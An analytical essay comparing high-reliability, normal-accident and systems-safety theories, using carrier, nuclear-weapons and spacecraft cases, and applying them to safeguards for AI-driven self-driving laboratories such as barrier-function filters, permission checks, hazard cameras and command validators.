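One of the four conditions the Berkeley researchers repeatedly found was an agreed priority for safety. On the carriers, crews tried to fly as much as possible within the limits this set. Rochlin later defined these organizations partly by their inability to trade safety easily for capacity. This seems too strong for the carriers. Moving aircraft around the deck would have been much less dangerous with fewer aboard, but the Navy wanted as many as would fit because a fuller ship is more useful in a war.

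Redundancy was another condition. A carrier has duplicate radar antennas and computers, but Rochlin and colleagues were more interested in duplication among people. Because a ship has no room for a spare crew, it relies partly on units that normally work below capacity, so they can take on a failed unit's tasks, and partly on people who know jobs other than their own.

The researchers also found a shared culture that made decentralized action possible. Roberts describes managers who monitored their subordinates' decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. People were unusually willing to report their own errors, and their superiors tended to reward them for it.

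The last condition was constant learning. These organizations cannot learn their main task by trial and error, because the first error might be catastrophic. Carrier crews learned from continual practice and from past accidents, which had shaped the written procedures. Almost everyone aboard was teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues credit the high turnover with some of the ship's reliability, since newcomers questioned old habits and long-serving petty officers defended them. New equipment also had to be proven against existing practice. Operators of sophisticated radar still logged data with grease pencils because that method worked.

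Roberts matched such practices to Perrow's two properties. According to Dekker and colleagues, continuous training, separate functions and direct sources of information countered complexity, while redundancy, differences of rank and bargaining countered tight coupling. Perrow argues that the technology largely fixes how complex and tightly coupled a system is, whereas Roberts treats both as conditions that people can partly offset by how they work.

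### The five processes

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention from the structure of these organizations to how people in them think. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarizes their paper, which examines what people do from moment to moment to stop small errors from growing. Their answer is "mindfulness", meaning noticing fine detail and being able to act on it. Engineers usually call a machine reliable if it does the same thing every time, but Weick thought that operators have to vary what they do as conditions change and should instead be consistent in how they make sense of events. He and his co-authors named five processes that maintain this consistency.

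*Preoccupation with failure* means treating any lapse or near miss as information about the whole system. When a sailor on one carrier reported a lost tool, which a jet engine might have sucked in, all the aircraft were grounded and the sailor received a commendation. This attitude also makes error counts hard to interpret. The 1999 paper cites Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. Few reports may therefore mean that a unit is safe or that its staff are afraid to speak.

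*Reluctance to simplify* means resisting the first convenient explanation. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a short summary of the five processes, gives an example from the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Staff there remind themselves that they have not yet experienced every way the plant could fail, nor worked out every way it could. Perrow would agree, but he would doubt that remembering this helps much in an emergency.

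*Sensitivity to operations* means keeping an up-to-date picture of the whole operation, which no one can do alone. *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) describes a nursing unit where nurses used to hand over their patients one at a time at the start of a shift. Now the whole group hears about every patient, so everyone knows which patients are most vulnerable and which colleagues may need help.

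*Commitment to resilience* means preparing to contain surprises as well as to prevent them. The Berkeley researchers watched a drill that simulated casualties on the bridge of a carrier. The bridge crew had been working below capacity, so the remaining members could take over the missing people's tasks.

*Deference to expertise* means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, even when others outrank them. The 1999 paper called this "underspecification of structures", but Weick and Sutcliffe later dropped the phrase. In Vogus's example, respiratory therapists in a children's intensive care unit made the final decision on anything to do with breathing, although the doctors had higher status.

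The children's unit is also some of the more useful evidence for the theory, because researchers could compare the same unit over time. The unit was underperforming until a new leader introduced these practices, and it then became highly reliable. After the leader left, it returned to its old habits and results. This suggests that the practices made a difference, though a gifted leader may have improved other things too. It also suggests that the practices are fragile. Vogus doubts that an organization is highly reliable at all if it depends on one person.

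*High reliability organizations* (2019) observes that the five processes leave out some factors that other researchers considered very important. For example, the list doesn't require leaders to put safety ahead of output, so even a thoroughly mindful crew could work for managers who cut its training time.

### Which organizations qualify

In 1990, Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if there were tens of thousands of times when it could have failed with catastrophic results but did not.

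Some arithmetic shows what such a record is worth. Suppose every occasion carries the same independent probability *p* of catastrophe. The probability of getting through *n* occasions without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 on each occasion, the chance of getting through 30,000 occasions without one is about 5%. A clean record over 30,000 occasions is fairly good evidence that the true risk is below 1 in 10,000 each time. But an organization with a 1 in 10,000 risk and 10,000 such occasions a year would still average about one catastrophe a year. This inference also depends on someone's judgement of when a catastrophe was possible, and on conditions staying the same. Systems-safety engineers also question whether the organizations in the original studies were complex or tightly coupled at all.

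More seriously, the test uses organizations selected by their outcome. If researchers visit only organizations with excellent records, they can't tell whether those that failed had the same culture, redundancy and training. Perrow had complained about the reverse mistake, in which investigators look only at plants that had accidents. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still choose their cases by outcome.

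Vogus adds that the flight decks and control rooms were already highly reliable when the researchers arrived, so it was never clear what had made them reliable. He calls the lack of a tested way to make an unreliable organization reliable "a fundamental failing in the literature". Hospital studies consistently associate the practices with fewer medication errors and patient falls. But well-run hospitals might have both the practices and the better outcomes for other reasons, and Vogus wants randomized trials.

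*High reliability organizations* points out that researchers could rate an organization on the five processes before any serious failure. Vogus and Sutcliffe have developed a survey that does this for hospital units. Comparing such ratings with later results would be a fairer test, provided that nobody changed the ratings afterwards.

If an organization loses the high-reliability label as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against the theory. Relabelling is tempting nonetheless. In 2001 an American submarine, the USS Greeneville, struck a Japanese fishing vessel. APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, attributes the collision partly to a sonar operator and a technician who did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. It concludes that the submarine's culture had gone from high reliability to low within hours, which may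 be true.

### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to test both theories against the same evidence. He worked out where their predictions differ and compared those predictions with the history of American nuclear weapons.

| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can make it the top priority | It competes with other goals |
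| Redundancy | Backups compensate for unreliable parts | Backups add complexity and can cause accidents |
| Authority | Local decisions within a shared culture can handle surprises | The system needs central and local control at once |
| Training | Constant practice keeps people ready | Nobody can practise for what nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations learn from errors and simulations | People deny or misreport errors, so the lessons get lost |

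Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test of Perrow's normal accident theory. Nobody had detonated one by accident, the crews were disciplined, and everyone involved had reason to care about safety, so if high-reliability theory was right about any organization, it should have been right about this one. Since there was no accidental war to study, Sagan looked for near misses in what Princeton University Press describes as formerly classified archives.

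One near miss came on 28 October 1962, late in the Cuban missile crisis. The military had hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey towards Cuba to watch for missiles. Its operators were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon. They mistook the combination for a real attack and reported that a missile was about to hit Florida, near Tampa. The warning reached the air defence command, but nothing exploded at the predicted time of impact.

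Neither the tape nor the satellite was dangerous alone, but together they misled trained people, who had too little time to work out why. This is very close to what Perrow means by a system accident in the making. The lesson did not last, and in November 1979 American warning screens again showed a simulated Soviet attack as a real one.

The other case took place in Greenland in January 1968. The United States kept a large radar at Thule to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the radar went silent, commanders would need to know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed. As backups, they had sensors near the base to detect a nuclear explosion and a B-52 bomber circling overhead so that its crew could look. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs because it was also one of those the Air Force kept in the air ready to retaliate.

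According to PS Audio's *command and control*, some rubber cushions blocked a heating vent in the bomber's cabin and caught fire. The crew could not put the fire out, the aircraft lost power, and they bailed out. It crashed on the ice seven miles from the base. Conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Wentworth repeats a late friend's recollection that the aircraft narrowly missed the building that the sensor cables ran through. This second-hand account may exaggerate how close the aircraft came, since it crashed seven miles away.

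The Air Force had added the bomber to prevent a false alarm, but Sagan describes how it could have caused a convincing one if it had hit the base. The radar and the bomber would have gone silent together, as they would in a Soviet attack. If one of the bombs had also detonated, the sensors would have detected a nuclear explosion, and all three sources of warning would have wrongly indicated an attack.

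The Pentagon then ended these airborne alert flights. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that this was seven years after a bomber accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two years after another off the coast of Spain. An organization that learned well from accidents would probably have ended the flights before the third.

Sagan concluded that the evidence supported normal accident theory more strongly, and that the good record was partly due to luck. He held much the same view twenty years later, when he wrote in *On the Brink*, a review of a book about nuclear accidents, that "accidents will happen" and that American policy too often rests on the assumption that they won't.

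### When backups make things worse

The Thule case is part of Sagan's wider argument about redundancy, which he makes in the book and in a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear sites. If a backup takes over smoothly, staff may not notice that the main part has failed, and they then have less protection than they think. Redundancy can also spread responsibility so that each person expects someone else to catch the error. And it can encourage risk, because people who trust a second cooling pump may run the plant hotter than they would with one.

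Backups may also share a weakness that nobody has noticed. In November 1961 the headquarters of the US bomber force lost contact with its warning stations over several lines at once. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation reports that every line ran through one relay station in Colorado, which had failed. The lines were supposed to be independent, so the only explanations at the time seemed to be an enemy attack or an extraordinary coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines.

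As a rough illustration, suppose each line fails 1% of the time. If three lines are independent, all of them fail together one time in a million. If one failure in ten instead comes from a shared cause that disables every line, all three fail together about one time in a thousand, and adding a fourth line hardly changes that rate.

A backup also worked during the 1961 alarm, when headquarters reached a B-52 flying near Thule and its crew confirmed by radio that there had been no attack. Just over six years later, another bomber on airborne alert near the base nearly caused a false alarm. Sagan's argument is better read as a warning to check what backups share and what new hazards they bring than as a case against having any.

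Rochlin and colleagues saw no sign that the carriers' dozen listeners left responsibility to one another, though this would be an obvious place to look for it. Landings are frequent and a wrong setting can have immediate consequences, which may keep people alert. Someone guarding against an event that has never happened doesn't get these reminders.

### The reply to Sagan

La Porte answered Sagan in 1994 in *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He objected that Sagan had turned field observations into a theory that good organization prevents accidents, which the Berkeley group had never claimed. He said the group had described how some organizations worked so well and had stressed how hard this was to sustain. He considered the two approaches complementary. According to Dekker and colleagues, La Porte also cautioned in 1996 that the characteristics his group had found might be necessary for high reliability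 but were not sufficient.

A defender of high-reliability theory could also read the near misses as examples of resilience, on the grounds that each ended safely because somebody checked, waited or doubted the warning. This is a reasonable reading of the 1961 alarm, where people had a way to check and used it. It doesn't fit Thule, where nobody's actions prevented a false warning of war and the aircraft happened to come down somewhere else.

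La Porte's reply accurately represents what his group wrote, but it leaves the theory with a much weaker claim. If the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, an organization that lacks one has reason to worry, but meeting them all doesn't assure it of safety. The evidence doesn't establish even that the conditions are necessary, because the Berkeley group never looked for organizations that stayed safe without them.

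## Systems safety: preventing unsafe interactions by design

Perrow and the Berkeley researchers argued mainly about whether people can run a complex, tightly coupled system safely. Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides overlook how much of that complexity and coupling engineers choose. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues treat safety as a problem of designing both a system's machinery and the organization that runs it.

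### Remedies other than redundancy

Perrow's pessimism depends on the claim that efforts to make a complex system safer also make it more complex. Leveson and colleagues agree that this is true of redundancy. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint had two rubber seals. Managers agreed to launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail.

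Redundancy is only one way to make a system safer, and Leveson and colleagues rank it among the least effective and most expensive. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove parts the system doesn't need, or loosen the connections between the parts that remain. They can also add an interlock, which blocks an action when conditions would make it dangerous. A plug that fits only the correct socket prevents a wiring mistake without anyone having to watch it. Dulac and colleagues add that designers don't have to foresee every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats on a ship, are useful whatever the cause.

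This is a little unfair to Perrow, who also recommended smaller plants and looser links between their parts. The criticism of his chart is stronger. He gave each industry a single position on it, but plants in the same industry can have very different designs. Leveson and colleagues suspect that he generalized from American nuclear power, where the authorities had required one basic design. They also point out that he rated space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers deliberately use loose coupling. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred complexity and coupling partly from how often each kind of system had accidents. If he did, using the chart to explain those accidents is circular.

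Leveson and colleagues also say the chart doesn't match accident records. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell but rarely crash, while mining is lower on the chart and has always been dangerous. Like Wolf's refinery data, though, these records cover accidents of every kind, not just system accidents. A better objection is that the chart leaves out the hazard. A bakery could have any number of interacting steps without threatening its neighbours, because it has no poison and little energy to release. Similarly, two laboratories with identical robots and software could differ greatly in danger if one mixed food dyes and the other made explosives.

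### Accidents in which no part fails

In Perrow's definition, every accident starts with a failure. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), argues that many modern accidents involve no failed part. One of her examples happened in a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was.

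One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the controls steady, as specified. By coincidence, it had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

The design lacked a rule that the reactor must never contain fresh catalyst without enough cooling. The low oil was arguably a fault, but the gearbox didn't heat the reactor, and a more reliable computer would have held the water at the same low rate. Holding the controls steady is a good response only when the plant is already in a safe state, and this plant was still changing from one state to another.

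NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way in 1999, although its legs and software both met their specifications. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced brief false signals, which was normal for that design. The software treated the signals as evidence of a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, is built around constraints, which are limits on what the parts of a system may do. For example, the power must be off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open. An accident happens when a necessary constraint is missing or unenforced. The person or program enforcing a constraint also needs an accurate picture of the system's current state, which the lander's software didn't have.

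The model covers organizations as well as machines. Dulac and colleagues apply it to the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, which made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the responsible ministry, so officials stopped receiving the results they needed to do their jobs. Together, these changes removed the feedback that kept the water safe, although no single decision looks like a failed part.

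Perrow could reply that missing constraints are easy to see only after an accident. Leveson's answer is to start from the harm, list the constraints that would prevent it, and then list the ways each constraint could be broken. This would probably have caught the reactor problem, because a reaction without enough cooling is a well-known danger. The lander case is less clear, since somebody would also have had to realize that unfolding the legs could resemble a landing.

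The evidence for the method is also limited. Leveson and colleagues have applied it to the drug industry, outpatient surgery and several NASA programmes. In one NASA study, they calculated that trying to speed up development would shorten the schedule by less than 2% and seriously reduce the safety of the design. These studies show that engineers can use the method on large organizations and learn from it, but not that organizations that use it have fewer accidents.

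### Why reliability is not safety

Leveson and colleagues criticize high-reliability theory for treating reliability and safety as the same thing. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions, whereas safety means freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product reliably for years while poisoning the people who live nearby, and a plant that never starts up is unreliable but harms no one.

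This complaint is partly about the definition of "reliable." Weick would call a crew reliable if it broke a bad rule to prevent an accident, while Dulac and colleagues would call it unreliable but safe. The distinction matters more for machines, which repeat the same action every time. A robot arm that heats every vial for exactly ten minutes is reliable by the engineering definition, even when the planner has chosen a mixture that should not be heated.

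### The dispute over air traffic control

Leveson and colleagues deny that the Berkeley group's main examples, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, are complex or tightly coupled. Designers have divided the airspace into sectors and restricted how controllers hand aircraft from one to the next. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, a carrier can usually delay or divert a flight. If this is right, the good safety records of these organizations support Perrow's theory, under which such systems should be fairly safe.

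La Porte and Consolini also wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", a level of understanding that nobody has of Perrow's complex systems. The organizations' technology had also changed slowly, and air traffic control had stayed much the same for about 30 years. Leveson and colleagues doubt that practices from such settled work will transfer to organizations that keep introducing new technology. They similarly argue that putting safety first is easier for an organization whose main purpose is safety than for one that exists to sell products or pursue scientific knowledge.

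They seem right about air traffic control. Perrow thought wider spacing between aircraft had loosened its coupling. But that spacing exists only because controllers maintain it all day, so the organization deserves some of the credit. The argument is less convincing for the crowded flight deck that Rochlin and colleagues described, where an aircraft short of fuel can't wait long to land.

Local authority also has limits, according to the same critique. Abandoning a landing on a carrier is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic, but it can be riskier at a busy airport. Leveson and colleagues describe near misses in which a pilot abandoned a landing and came too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Neither pilot could see the whole situation, so preventing these near misses required new procedures or runways. Pressing a stop button in a laboratory can also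 be unsafe if the experiment has no safe state to stop in.

### A safety boundary for a laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026) applies this kind of thinking to self-driving laboratories, although it draws mainly on control engineering and the rules for self-driving cars. A language-model planner can write valid code for a dangerous experiment, so *Safe-SDL* places three safeguards between the planner and the equipment.

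The first is an operational design domain, which is a description of the conditions in which the laboratory may run without people. Engineers write it as a set of limits on the laboratory's state *x*, a long list of numbers that includes temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of chemicals. Each limit is a function *c* that must stay at or below zero:

*cᵢ*(*x*) ≤ 0 for every limit *i*

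For a maximum temperature of 80 °C, the function is the temperature minus 80. Other limits can keep incompatible chemicals apart, bar a robot from part of the room, or fix the order of two steps.

A limit of this kind shows whether the laboratory is safe now, but not whether it is about to become unsafe. The second safeguard, a control barrier function, therefore restricts how quickly the laboratory may approach a limit. It filters the planner's commands, passing safe ones unchanged and replacing each unsafe one with the closest safe command.

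The third safeguard is a staged protocol called CRUTD, after its steps Create, Read, Undergo, Test and Do. *Safe-SDL* illustrates it with a planner that proposes adding all the catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly.

1. **Create.** The planner submits the request, and the software logs it with the reasoning behind it.
2. **Read.** The software reserves the equipment, so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
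3. **Undergo.** A digital twin, which is a computer simulation of the laboratory, runs the command. It predicts that the temperature would shoot up to 300 °C.
4. **Test.** The software compares the whole predicted course of the experiment with the limits, rejects the command and asks for a slower addition. The planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this version passes.
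5. **Do.** The equipment carries out the command, and the software aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

The software then confirms that the laboratory has reached the intended state before releasing the equipment. This last check would help catch silent faults in mobile robots, such as a dropped vial, if a sensor can detect them.

### A worked example of the barrier function

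Suppose a vessel has to stay below 80 °C. If *T* is its temperature, the remaining margin is *h* = 80 − *T*. The barrier function limits how fast this margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

Engineers choose the value of γ. If they set it to 0.1 per minute, the vessel may warm by at most 0.1 × (80 − *T*) °C per minute. At 70 °C the margin is 10 °C, so the limit is 1 °C per minute. The filter would reduce a planned rate of 3 °C per minute to 1 °C per minute and leave a rate of 0.5 °C per minute unchanged.

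The rule gets stricter as the vessel gets hotter. At 79 °C it allows warming of only 0.1 °C per minute. A vessel that started at 70 °C and always warmed as fast as the rule allowed would reach about 76.3 °C after ten minutes and 79.5 °C after thirty, but would never reach 80 °C.

Now suppose the reaction produces enough heat to warm the vessel by 1.5 °C per minute, and the equipment has a heater but no cooler. The filter can at most turn the heater off. The vessel still warms faster than the 1 °C per minute the rule allows, so no permitted command satisfies the rule and the guarantee fails. At a steady 1.5 °C per minute, the vessel passes 80 °C in under seven minutes, and probably sooner, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

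A small cooler would not be enough. One that removes 0.5 °C per minute satisfies the rule at 70 °C, but close to 80 °C the rule requires removing almost the full 1.5 °C per minute. *Safe-SDL* requires mathematically that some available command satisfy the rule in every safe state. In practice, somebody has to check before the experiment starts that the cooling is strong enough across the whole permitted range.

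The filter also needs an accurate model of the reaction. If the model omits the heat that the reaction gives off, the filter will cut the request for 3 °C per minute to 1, but the reaction will add another 1.5. The vessel will then warm at 2.5 °C per minute while the filter's calculation shows a safe rate. A faulty thermometer could cause a similar error.

### What *Safe-SDL* demonstrates

The barrier function comes from established control theory, and the guarantee is sound if its assumptions hold. *Safe-SDL* also shows that parts of the design already exist. UniLabOS, an operating system for laboratories, authorizes an operation and then uses sensors to check that it happened. Another system, Osprey, requires a person to approve a plan before any hardware moves.

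Beyond this, most of the framework is a proposal, and *Safe-SDL* leaves empirical results from deployment to future versions, according to a note at the end. It calls the catalyst story a documented intervention but doesn't identify the reaction or say when it happened, so the story is better read as an illustration than as evidence that the protocol has prevented an accident. *Safe-SDL* also cites the poor results of language models on LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety knowledge. Those results are a good reason to want independent checks, but they don't show that these particular checks work.

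*Safe-SDL* requires too little evidence before reducing human oversight. It would let a laboratory move from constant human monitoring to running alone within fixed limits after a series of operations without incidents, typically hundreds. But 300 operations without an incident only rule out, with 95% confidence, an incident rate above about 1 in 100. At that rate, a laboratory that performed 30 operations a day would have an incident every three or four days.

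### An AI agent with limited authority

Liu and colleagues have tested a narrower design on a real instrument. Their agent, which chose measurements on the plate of 28 small reactions within limits a researcher approved, cannot send commands directly to the instrument. Each request goes through a series of software checks. The first compares it with the approved limits and the emergency-stop setting, and the second confirms that the sample exists. A program on the instrument's computer then checks that the method is on an approved list and that nobody else is using the instrument.

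During the campaign the agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act. Three were identical requests in a row, which might have become an endless loop, and three would have queued a sample that was already waiting. Two came while another session was using the instrument, two would have set up a campaign that already existed, and one came when the queue was full. Each refusal included an explanation, and the agent changed its approach. It never exceeded its injection limit or requested an unapproved method.

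These results are good evidence that the checks can manage requests to a shared instrument. The problem fits Leveson's model, which emphasizes constraints on how parts interact. It is less clear how much harm the checks prevented, since a duplicate injection mostly wastes time and a little solvent.

The checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. Liu and colleagues say the software only controls which requests reach the instrument. People prepared all the reactions, and the agent only measured them. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so its performance in a real emergency is unknown. The researchers suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

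The researcher's change to the injection limit, which bypassed the approval step, is a useful case for Leveson's approach. The agent stayed within its authority throughout, but the rules for changing its limits had a gap.

### Cameras that watch for hazards

The two Liverpool systems, Chemist Eye and PREVENT, are designed to detect hazards as they arise. Chemist Eye monitors the room with ordinary, depth and infrared cameras. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks whether people are wearing lab coats and whether anyone has collapsed. The infrared cameras are used to find hot spots, with the alarm set at 55 °C in the tests. When the system detects a danger, it alerts people and uses the model to choose where to send the mobile robots.

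Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested the system by replaying recordings from a laboratory with three mobile robots, which let them stage emergencies without endangering anyone. An August 2025 version of their paper gives headline figures of 97% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where the robots should go. The later version gives 88% for spotting hazards.

The 2025 results depended heavily on how the researchers asked the questions. When they asked one model a yes-or-no question about whether a person was wearing a lab coat, it was right 74% of the time. When they combined several questions and searched the answers for words such as "white" and "coat", the same model was right 97.5% of the time. One question about a person's posture produced answers in the wrong format 93% of the time.

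Moving robots away from a fire was even harder. The researchers tried two models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3, with a flat map and a three-dimensional one, and varied how much help the models received. The table gives the number of successes out of ten attempts.

| Information given to the model | LLaVA-7B, flat map | LLaVA-7B, 3D map | LLaVA-Phi3, flat map | LLaVA-Phi3, 3D map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
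| Map only | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Map and a list of all valid positions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Map and a list of safe positions only | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The failures included sending robots close to the fire. Both models did well only after the researchers used safety perimeters around people and hazards to remove the dangerous positions from the list. Most of the protection therefore came from a simple geometric constraint, which is what Leveson would recommend. But even with the filtered list, LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only three and five attempts out of ten when the emergency was an injured person instead of a fire.

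Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions by themselves, though they could usefully alert people, who would then decide. They suggest marking out safe areas for the robots in advance. That seems the better design, because software could then send each robot to the nearest safe area it can reach, without using a language model.

PREVENT puts the sensors on the robot. While the robot drives, a camera examines the floor up to 0.7 metres ahead and a gas sensor tests the air for chemical vapours. Before the arm picks anything up, the robot pauses to inspect the spot. A small neural network first checks for a hazard, and a vision-language model then identifies it, for example as a spill or a badly capped vial. The robot can carry on, stop and resume after a second check, or stop, send a person a picture and wait for permission.

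The second check is meant to reduce false alarms. Veeramani and colleagues staged hazards in a working robotic procedure for analysing powders, and report that PREVENT missed none of them and raised no false alarms. It also did better than the average of the same sensors used separately. The result is promising, but because the researchers chose the hazards, it is weak evidence of how PREVENT would handle ones nobody thought to include.

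### Do safeguards add complexity?

Perrow's objection to added safeguards applies to the filters, simulations and cameras. Dulac and colleagues accept that it applies to barriers in general, noting that a new barrier creates a new sequence of failures that includes its own failure.

The best evidence for Perrow on this point comes from an experimental NASA aircraft. Engineers gave it two versions of its control software in case one contained an error, and a third program to manage them. According to Leveson, every software problem found in flight testing came from this third program, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

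PREVENT may contain a small example of one safeguard overriding another. In its published procedure for driving, the robot stops if either the camera or the gas sensor detects a hazard. To guard against false alarms, a vision-language model then classifies the scene, and the robot continues if the model labels it safe. If the gas sensor detected a leak of an invisible vapour, the model could label the scene safe and cancel a correct alarm. The tests did not expose a problem, and the working software may handle this case separately.

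A limit on injections that people set purely for safety can also change how the planning agent searches. Liu and colleagues replayed their recorded data to see how the agent behaved under different limits. With tight limits, it chose the most informative samples and typically found the best reaction at about the seventh injection. In the one run where the limit allowed it to measure all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction at the 21st.

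Leveson replies that some safeguards remove interactions. If ten devices can all affect one another, there are 45 possible interacting pairs. Adding a monitor connected to all ten raises the number to 55, while splitting the devices into two groups of five, with a single controlled link between the groups, lowers it to 21. Counting pairs is a crude measure, since one dangerous pair may be worse than forty harmless ones, but the example shows that making a system safer need not make it more complex.

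Laboratory safeguards can remove unsafe interactions or introduce new ones. Reserving an instrument for one user at a time adds some software, but it prevents two programs from sending conflicting commands. Removing dangerous positions from a robot's list has a similar effect. A camera that monitors for hazards leaves every dangerous interaction possible and adds some more. For example, Chemist Eye freezes the mobile robots when it detects a missing lab coat, so a false detection can interrupt an experiment on the other side of the room.

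Added complexity can still be worth accepting. Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, trained 15 neural networks to move a robot arm and used disagreement between them as a sign that the robot was in an unfamiliar situation. When the disagreement stays high, a simpler program with fixed rules takes over. This adds 14 networks, a switch and several thresholds to tune. In tests on lifting, placing and inserting laboratory objects, the arm completed more tasks and had fewer serious safety violations than with a single network. Perrow's objection is still a good reason to test the switch between the two controllers as carefully as the controllers themselves.

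On balance, Perrow is right about safeguards that monitor and react, but designers have more alternatives than he suggests. The most dependable ones work without software. *Safe-SDL* recommends limiting the total energy an experiment can release and fitting pressure vessels with discs that burst before the vessel does. It gives the example of a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene.

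Such measures can reduce efficiency, as Perrow and Leveson both accept. A research laboratory also has less freedom than a factory to replace a hazardous material, because that material may be what it is studying.

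## Are self-driving laboratories interactively complex?

Perrow's theory applies to a self-driving laboratory only if the laboratory's parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly work out. His chart of industries doesn't settle this, so the evidence has to come from the laboratories. In the most useful study, researchers deliberately broke the laboratory programs.

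### Deliberate bugs in a chemistry laboratory

The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia automates organic chemistry. One of its experiment decks has a robot arm and five other devices: a machine that doses solids, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a heated shaker and a hotplate. Researchers control them with short Python scripts, which students can quickly learn to write. Small mistakes in such scripts have broken equipment. For example, the dosing machine's glass door has broken when a programmer forgot the command to open it.

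*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checks each command before it reaches a device. The team drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's researchers, and checks already in the experiment scripts. Where the recordings and the researchers disagreed, the team followed the researchers. Eleven of the rules are general, such as never moving the arm into a device whose door is closed. Another four apply only to the Hein Lab, such as adding solids to a container before liquids.

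RABIT keeps a record of the state of every device. When a script issues a command, RABIT checks whether the current state allows it. If not, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. If so, RABIT predicts the state the devices should end up in, lets the command run, and then reads their actual state. It treats any mismatch as a malfunction.

Many devices already have limits of their own. A hotplate can refuse to go above a set temperature, and an arm can refuse coordinates that would drive it into the ground. These limits can't stop two arms from colliding, because each limit depends on one device and a collision depends on both. Suppose one arm is at position *p*, the other is at position *q*, and they collide if they come closer than a distance *d*:

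|*p* − *q*| < *d*

A given *p* may be safe for one value of *q* and dangerous for another. The first arm's controller can't determine which without the second arm's position, and arms from different manufacturers usually use separate coordinate systems. The glass door poses a similar problem because the arm's own limits don't depend on whether the door is open.

Testing this on the real deck would have been risky, so Wattoo and colleagues built a cheap copy with two educational robot arms and devices made from cardboard or toys. A collaborator acted as a naive programmer and made 16 small changes to the scripts, such as deleting a command or altering a coordinate. The unsafe behaviour fell into four categories.

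| Unsafe behaviour | Example | What RABIT did at first |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandling the dosing machine's door | The arm moves in while the door is closed | Raised an alert every time |
| Two arms colliding | One arm moves to a spot near the vial rack while the other is waiting there | Raised no alert |
| Running without a vial | The script omits the pick-up command and the arm continues empty-handed | Raised no alert |
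| Wrong coordinates | Someone changes a pick-up height from 0.10 to 0.08 | Raised an alert if the arm was empty, but too late if it held a vial, which hit the platform and broke |

The researchers first tried to prevent collisions by converting both arms to one coordinate system, but the positions were wrong by 3 centimetres on average. They then either parked one arm while the other moved or put an imaginary wall between them. Both remedies replace a condition on the two arms' positions with a limit on a single arm's position. When the second arm is parked, *q* is fixed, and the first arm only has to avoid a known place. The researchers also changed RABIT to allow for the size of a vial in the gripper. They had no remedy for the missing vial, because the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it.

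RABIT caught 8 of the 16 bugs at first and 12 after these changes. It never raised a false alarm. The revised version caught all six bugs that could have broken expensive equipment. The four it missed would have wasted chemicals or damaged cheaper things nearby. It caught one of those four when a simulator was added to check the arm's whole path.

RABIT's original detection of 8 out of 16 bugs is probably the fairest guide to how it would handle new mistakes, because the researchers improved RABIT after seeing these bugs. With only 16 bugs, that result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the rate to expect in practice.

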